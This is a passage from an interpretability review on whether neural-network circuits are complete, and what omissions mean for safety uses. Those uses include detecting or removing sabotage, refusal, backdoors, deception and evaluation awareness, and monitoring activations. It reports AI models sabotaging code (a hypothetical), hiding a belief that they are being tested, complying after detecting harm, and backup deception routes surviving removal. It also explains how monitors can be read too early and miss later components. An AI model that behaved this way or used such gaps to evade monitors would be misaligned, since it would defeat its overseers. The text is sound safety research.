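
All of these tests use a finite sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead proved that a circuit agrees with its model over a continuous range. Their first guarantee is that

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every input z within a set distance of the test inputs, where f_C is the circuit's output, f_G is the model's and δ is the permitted difference. To prove it, they join a copy of the circuit to the full network and use verification software to bound the difference between the two outputs. The second guarantee covers ablation. It requires the circuit to stay close to the model for every set of values that the complement could take over a range of inputs, rather than only for zeros or averages.

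They tested both guarantees on small image classifiers. Circuits found by ordinary sampling met the first guarantee only 9.5–46.5% of the time, depending on the dataset. Circuits found with the verifier always met it and were only slightly larger. Finding each one took an average of 3 to 50 minutes, compared with less than half a second by sampling. Verification software can't yet handle large language models.

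These guarantees cover faithfulness, not completeness. In the earlier example where either A or B is enough, the circuit {A} can pass both tests even though it omits B.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee about the data used for discovery. They run an existing discovery method on 1,000 random subsamples of the dataset and keep a component only if the method selects it nearly every time. They then prove, with 99.9% confidence, that these decisions would survive up to r additions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

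r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

Here p is the probability of leaving out each example, τ is the required share of subsamples, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The paper's usual settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, give r = 1, so the guarantee covers a single change. Larger datasets allow larger values of r, up to 59 in the paper's experiments. The theorem doesn't cover components on which the subsamples disagree, and these could still join the circuit after a change.

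Anani and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and GPT-2 small. On the indirect object identification task, the certified circuit needed 58% fewer edges than an ordinary one to reach the same perfect accuracy. But a stable circuit need not behave like its model. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, certified circuits for one image classifier were 94% accurate, while the full model was 7% accurate. Each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so one that always output that class would have scored 100%. High accuracy on this test therefore can't show that the circuit explains how the model classifies images.

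### What a claim of completeness should state

A claim that a circuit is complete means little without the conditions under which researchers tested it. For Gao and Gao's smaller circuit, the claim could take this form:

| What to state | The 79-head circuit |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and measure | Choosing the right one of two labels, measured by the average margin |
| Inputs | Short labelled sentences in two classes, with invented labels |
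| Level of detail | Attention heads, tested only at the last position |
| Ablation | Average or resampled outputs from prompts with the same pair of labels |
| Remaining gap | 23–51% of the margin, mostly from many small contributions in early layers; some late heads oppose the behaviour |
| Search effort | Every head in layers 0–27 ablated alone; no reported search for worst-case subsets or a second circuit |

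The fourth premise of the argument is that a circuit is incomplete if it omits other routes to the behaviour. This is true under Wang and colleagues' definition, as long as the omitted routes affect the result of some subset test. But completeness is all or nothing in this premise, even though omissions can be large or trivial and matter for different purposes. If a missing route supplies 5% of a behaviour, the description of the other 95% is still intact. A dormant backup matters only to someone who wants to know what happens when part of the circuit is disabled.

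Not every omission involves another route. The 189-head circuit is incomplete mainly because it lacks heads that work against the behaviour, and many circuits fail on new inputs because researchers found them on too narrow a set of prompts. The premise is therefore correct as a definition, but it doesn't show that any particular circuit omits something important.

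## What incomplete circuits mean for safety-relevant behaviour

Whether an omission matters depends on what the circuit is used for. An incomplete circuit can be good enough to explain a single incident or detect a behaviour as it happens. But if the goal is to remove the behaviour or certify that a model doesn't have it, one missing route can be enough to cause failure.

### Four uses of a circuit

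Explaining an incident requires only the routes that were active at the time. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, a backup route that stayed dormant played no part in the decision. Anthropic investigates AI incidents, including some in which its Claude models attacked real computer systems. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" or which parts of the context drove its decision.

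Detecting a behaviour requires a signal that is present when the behaviour occurs and absent otherwise. The signal doesn't have to cause the behaviour, and the people who build the detector don't need to know every step that leads to the behaviour.

Removing a behaviour requires disabling every route that can produce it, including any that become active only once another is disabled. Certifying that the behaviour is absent is harder, because it requires ruling out undiscovered routes on untested inputs.

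Suppose a model sometimes sabotages the code it writes, through either of two routes, A and B. Both routes write the same signal, S, into the residual stream, which causes later layers to insert a bug. Researchers have found A but not B. In 1,000 cases of sabotage, A alone was active in 700, B alone in 100, and both in 200.

| Use | Relying on A | Relying on S |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Right in 700 cases, partial in 200, wrong in 100 | Shows that the signal was present, but not what produced it |
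| Detection | Catches 900 cases | Catches all 1,000 |
| Removal | Sabotage continues in 300 cases | Sabotage stops |
| Certification | A model that has only B would pass | A model that has only B would fail, if the tests activate B |

A detector that reads pathway A catches 90% of cases of the behaviour. Removing A prevents at most 70% of them, and none if pathway B also switches on whenever A is missing.

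S is a better target for detection and removal, but only if every route passes through it. Detection and removal at S would both miss a route that writes directly to the output. Every layer in a transformer can write directly to the output, so a shared point isn't guaranteed and researchers have to look for one. Chen and colleagues found something similar in the three edges shared by all 20 of their indirect object circuits. Removing a shared point can also damage other behaviours that rely on it, as the poor specificity of circuits made of heads and MLPs suggests.

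In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against treating a circuit as complete because it is sufficient for a behaviour. In one of their examples, a report concludes that a model's deception circuit is gone, but a backup pathway has emerged after the removal. They class this kind of false confidence as a current risk rather than a distant one.

### Refusal

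Several studies trace the refusal of harmful requests to a small share of a model's components. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched for what they call "functionally complete" safety circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The refusal circuit they report contains 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the neurons. Without it, the model complied with almost all the harmful test requests but kept about 92% of its general abilities.

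This makes a fully separate second route unlikely, at least for the kinds of request they tested. But they describe only two validation tests, running the circuit alone and running the model without it. Neither would reveal an alternative route that shares a step with the circuit, which the subset test is designed to detect. The search also penalises every component it keeps, which makes it less likely to include backups. The two tests therefore don't justify calling the circuit "functionally complete".

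Yu and colleagues also applied their method to backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone trains a model to show when the input contains a particular trigger. Removing a circuit that made up 0.42% of the model reduced the trigger's success rate from 100% to 0.4% and preserved more than 99% of the model's general usefulness. This is a good result for removing a known backdoor, but it doesn't help much with certifying that a model has none. The search needs examples of the trigger because it works by training the rest of the network to ignore it, and someone checking a model for unknown backdoors has no such examples.

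Refusal was similarly concentrated in the four Llama and Qwen chat models that Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*. Disabling a small share of the heads made harmful answers much more common. As more heads were disabled, Qwen-7B-Chat replied more often that it didn't understand the question, eventually 46% of the time. Someone who counted only harmful answers could wrongly conclude that a backup had restored refusal.

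Huang and colleagues argue that this concentration makes refusal fragile, so they trained models to spread it over more heads. Their method, a form of dropout, randomly switches off whole heads during training and scales up the rest to compensate, which discourages the model from relying on any particular head. The retrained models resisted attacks considerably better and remained about as useful for other tasks. Dropout may also explain why GPT-2 tolerates losing layers so well.

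Training of this kind makes a safeguard sturdier but harder to explain completely. Suppose refusal fails only if an attacker disables five separate routes, with a 50% chance of success on each. If these chances are independent, the attacker succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 50% with only one route. But a researcher who has a 90% chance of finding any given route has only a 59% chance of finding all five. The usual search methods also tend to miss redundant routes. The same redundancy makes a harmful behaviour harder to remove.

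The extra protection depends on the routes being separate. If all five rely on the same earlier step, such as recognising that a request is harmful, disabling that step disables them all.

### Heads that suppress refusal

Spreading refusal over many heads may matter less for detection. Earlier research found that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls refusal. If many heads write to this direction, that direction plays the role of S, and a detector can read it even if no one knows which heads contributed.

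In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used such a detector on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model would refuse. The probe was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples. They then applied it at every point in the models' thinking.

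In several models with weak safety training, the predicted chance of refusal rose and stayed high during the thinking, then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. These models seemed to detect that the requests were harmful but complied anyway. Models with stronger safety training showed little or no drop.

Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of heads, mostly in the deeper layers, that suppress refusal. Disabling about 3% of the heads reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. A circuit that lists only the heads that promote refusal would therefore omit a decisive part of the mechanism and wrongly predict that these models refuse.

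These results also show that a good detector can fail if it reads the model too early. A monitor that checked for refusal during the thinking would have found a strong signal, because the heads that suppress it act later. The equivalent in the sabotage example would be a component that adds or cancels S after the detector has read it.

The list of suppressing heads may be incomplete. Yin and colleagues scored each head by giving the probe that head's output alone, which measures only its direct effect. A head that works by changing where later heads attend, as the S-Inhibition Heads do in GPT-2 small, could score close to zero. Ablating the listed heads and then searching for others would show whether any remain.

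### Withheld answers and evaluation awareness

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied a behaviour closer to deception. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When a sentence before the question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, the model's accuracy fell to 48.1%.

In one study, features that detect harm interacted with refusal features inside the attention heads, and together they reduced the heads' attention to the correct option. Steering against a single refusal feature raised the number of correct answers from about 62 to about 120 out of 129 (93%).

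This shows that one feature strongly controls the behaviour, but nine or so answers were still wrong. Either the steering was too weak for these questions or something else also contributes. The result also doesn't show whether the features Goel and colleagues name could produce the wrong answers by themselves, which would take a faithfulness test. Because the score counts only right and wrong answers, it could also miss smaller contributions.

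Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs would leave out the mechanism because they hold attention patterns fixed.

Some recent work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, doesn't use circuits. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe a target model's activations in words, and another to reconstruct those activations from the description. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

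This tool is for detection and for explaining individual cases. It doesn't identify the components that produce the belief or act on it, so the tests of circuit completeness don't apply. The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, which is why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. A description that doesn't mention evaluation is weak evidence that the model is unaware of it.

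Deception raises a similar problem. Barez and colleagues cite work in which probes detected hidden deceptive behaviour that researchers had trained into models. Such a probe could work well without anyone having found a circuit for deception, but its success on planted behaviour doesn't show that it would catch deception that arises in another way. Ahmad and colleagues found small cores of neurons that help models judge whether a statement is true, which is a different task from misleading someone about it.

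### Circuits as evidence for regulators

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' "general logic". It also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. If a company tried to meet these requirements with a circuit, it would matter whether another competent analyst would reach the same conclusion.

Mahale (2026) tested this in *Explanation Multiplicity*, using the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. The study varied seven choices, including the discovery method, the ablation and the evaluation metric, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the chosen threshold. A fixed program then wrote a short statement about each circuit, of the kind a company might file, classifying the circuit as mainly in the early, middle or late layers and as sparse,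 moderate or distributed.

Mahale measured disagreement with a flip rate, the probability that two randomly chosen analyses lead to different statements. If N is the number of analyses and n_c the number that lead to statement c, then

flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

| Analyses compared | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All | 73.2% |
| Same ablation | 70.1% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
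| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, with statements that mention only the layers | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size, with statements that mention only the layers | 38.2% |

The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the analyses, and the next, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5%. Mahale proposes accepting a statement as evidence only if a large share of reasonable analyses produce it. Even the most lenient threshold in the study was 80%.

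The headline figure probably exaggerates how much careful analysts would disagree. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size, compared with about 50% for guessing. An analyst who checked faithfulness would reject many of the smallest circuits. But size doesn't fully explain the flips, since the flip rate was still 57% among circuits with 2,000 edges.

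Mahale says that the two most common statements contradict each other, but they could also be partial descriptions of one mechanism. Wang and colleagues' circuit runs from layer 0 to layer 11, so a researcher who found mostly its beginning would report early layers, and one who found mostly its end would report late layers. An incomplete circuit can therefore be misleading even if every component in it belongs there.

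Agreement between analysts wouldn't show that a circuit is complete. In Mahale's study, all the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement, but circuits that large touch nearly every part of the model, and random circuits of those sizes didn't disagree with each other either. Analysts could also agree because their methods miss the same things, such as components that can replace each other. The study covers one small model and one task, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

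An explanation that people rely on should also still hold after small changes to the input. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examined networks trained to translate a model's activations into interpretable features. They replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. The overlap, where 1 means no change, ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 when averaged over layers, depending on the model and type of network. When another model rewrote the whole sentence, the overlap ranged from 0.13 to 0.54.

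Some of this change is legitimate, because the language model may also process the new sentence differently. Its next-token prediction changed in 21% of the single-word edits. Ladner and Althoff therefore used verification software to bound the difference between the model and its replacement network over a range of inputs. Special training reduced this bound by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features that the feature would stay among the most active. Their guarantees cover one layer at a time, so they are far from certifying that a whole model lacks some behaviour.

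### How much assurance interpretability can offer

Developers can currently discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, only by trying it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that if developers could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and establish what dangerous knowledge a model has. These are forms of removal and certification, the uses of interpretability that require the most complete understanding.

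Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once held a similar view but now rejects it. Nanda (2025) argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that, without major breakthroughs, neither interpretability nor tests of a model's behaviour will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent systems. Several of his reasons concern completeness. Researchers have no ground truth to compare their explanations with, their tools leave errors, and models seem to contain a "long tail" of messy, half-learned rules alongside their cleaner mechanisms. It's therefore very hard to prove that a model has no circuit for deception, and unclear whether understanding 99% of the model would be enough.

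Nanda guesses that important capabilities, including deception, belong to the cleaner part. If so, the many omissions in current circuits may matter less than they appear to. But a guess about where deception would be is not enough to certify a model as safe, and a capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that interpretability tools can't read them.

A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could avoid having to prove a negative by running only that part, which would leave out any deception in the rest. This would replace the problem of completeness with one of faithfulness. Researchers would not need to find the missing routes, because they would have removed them, but the part they kept would have to reproduce all of the model's useful behaviour.

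Current circuits fall far short of this. Another commenter replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of the small parts of models they cover. Researchers could also miss something harmful in a part they think they understand, because they have misinterpreted it or because harmless pieces combine in unexpected ways.

Nanda still favours interpretability as one layer of defence among several. As in an ensemble, a weak detector can be valuable if it makes different mistakes from the others. If two detectors each miss 10% of cases and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of cases will get past both, but if they miss the same cases, the second adds nothing.

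Both companies' interpretability teams have since moved towards more immediate uses. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress by experiment. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence on this change.

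Anthropic's team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey reports that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models' activations and finding the causes of misbehaviour. One reason is that monitoring a model's written reasoning may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

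This shift suits the four uses, which have different requirements. A monitor can be useful without a complete circuit, and its developers can measure how often it fails on known cases. A claim that a model contains no deceptive mechanism can't be tested this way, because the most important cases are those nobody has found. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report what they searched, for example that they found no deception circuit among the highest-scoring 10% of components. Researchers should also avoid concluding that a model is safe because a simplified replacement for it contains no such circuit, since the model and the replacement can produce the same outputs in different ways.

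There is still a good case for studying circuits. Barez and colleagues expect mechanistic analysis to remain necessary in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss. They also give an example of incomplete explanations leading to better ones. Researchers proposed a mechanism for how small networks learn a family of mathematical operations, and others then proposed a different one. A later account showed that both were incomplete and combined them in a broader framework.

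Partial circuits can also improve training. Yin and colleagues selected the examples in which a model's internal tendency to refuse dropped most sharply before the answer. These examples made up less than 2% of the usual safety data, but fine-tuning on them improved safety about as much as using all of it. The researchers could do this without a complete account of refusal because they had a reliable sign of where it was failing.

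Circuit research can also help make monitors more reliable. A probe used as a monitor may perform well in tests because it reads a signal that all the known routes share, or because the tests happen to activate only one route. Researchers can't tell which from the probe's accuracy alone, but they can by tracing the routes, which can also show whether any component acts after the point the probe reads.
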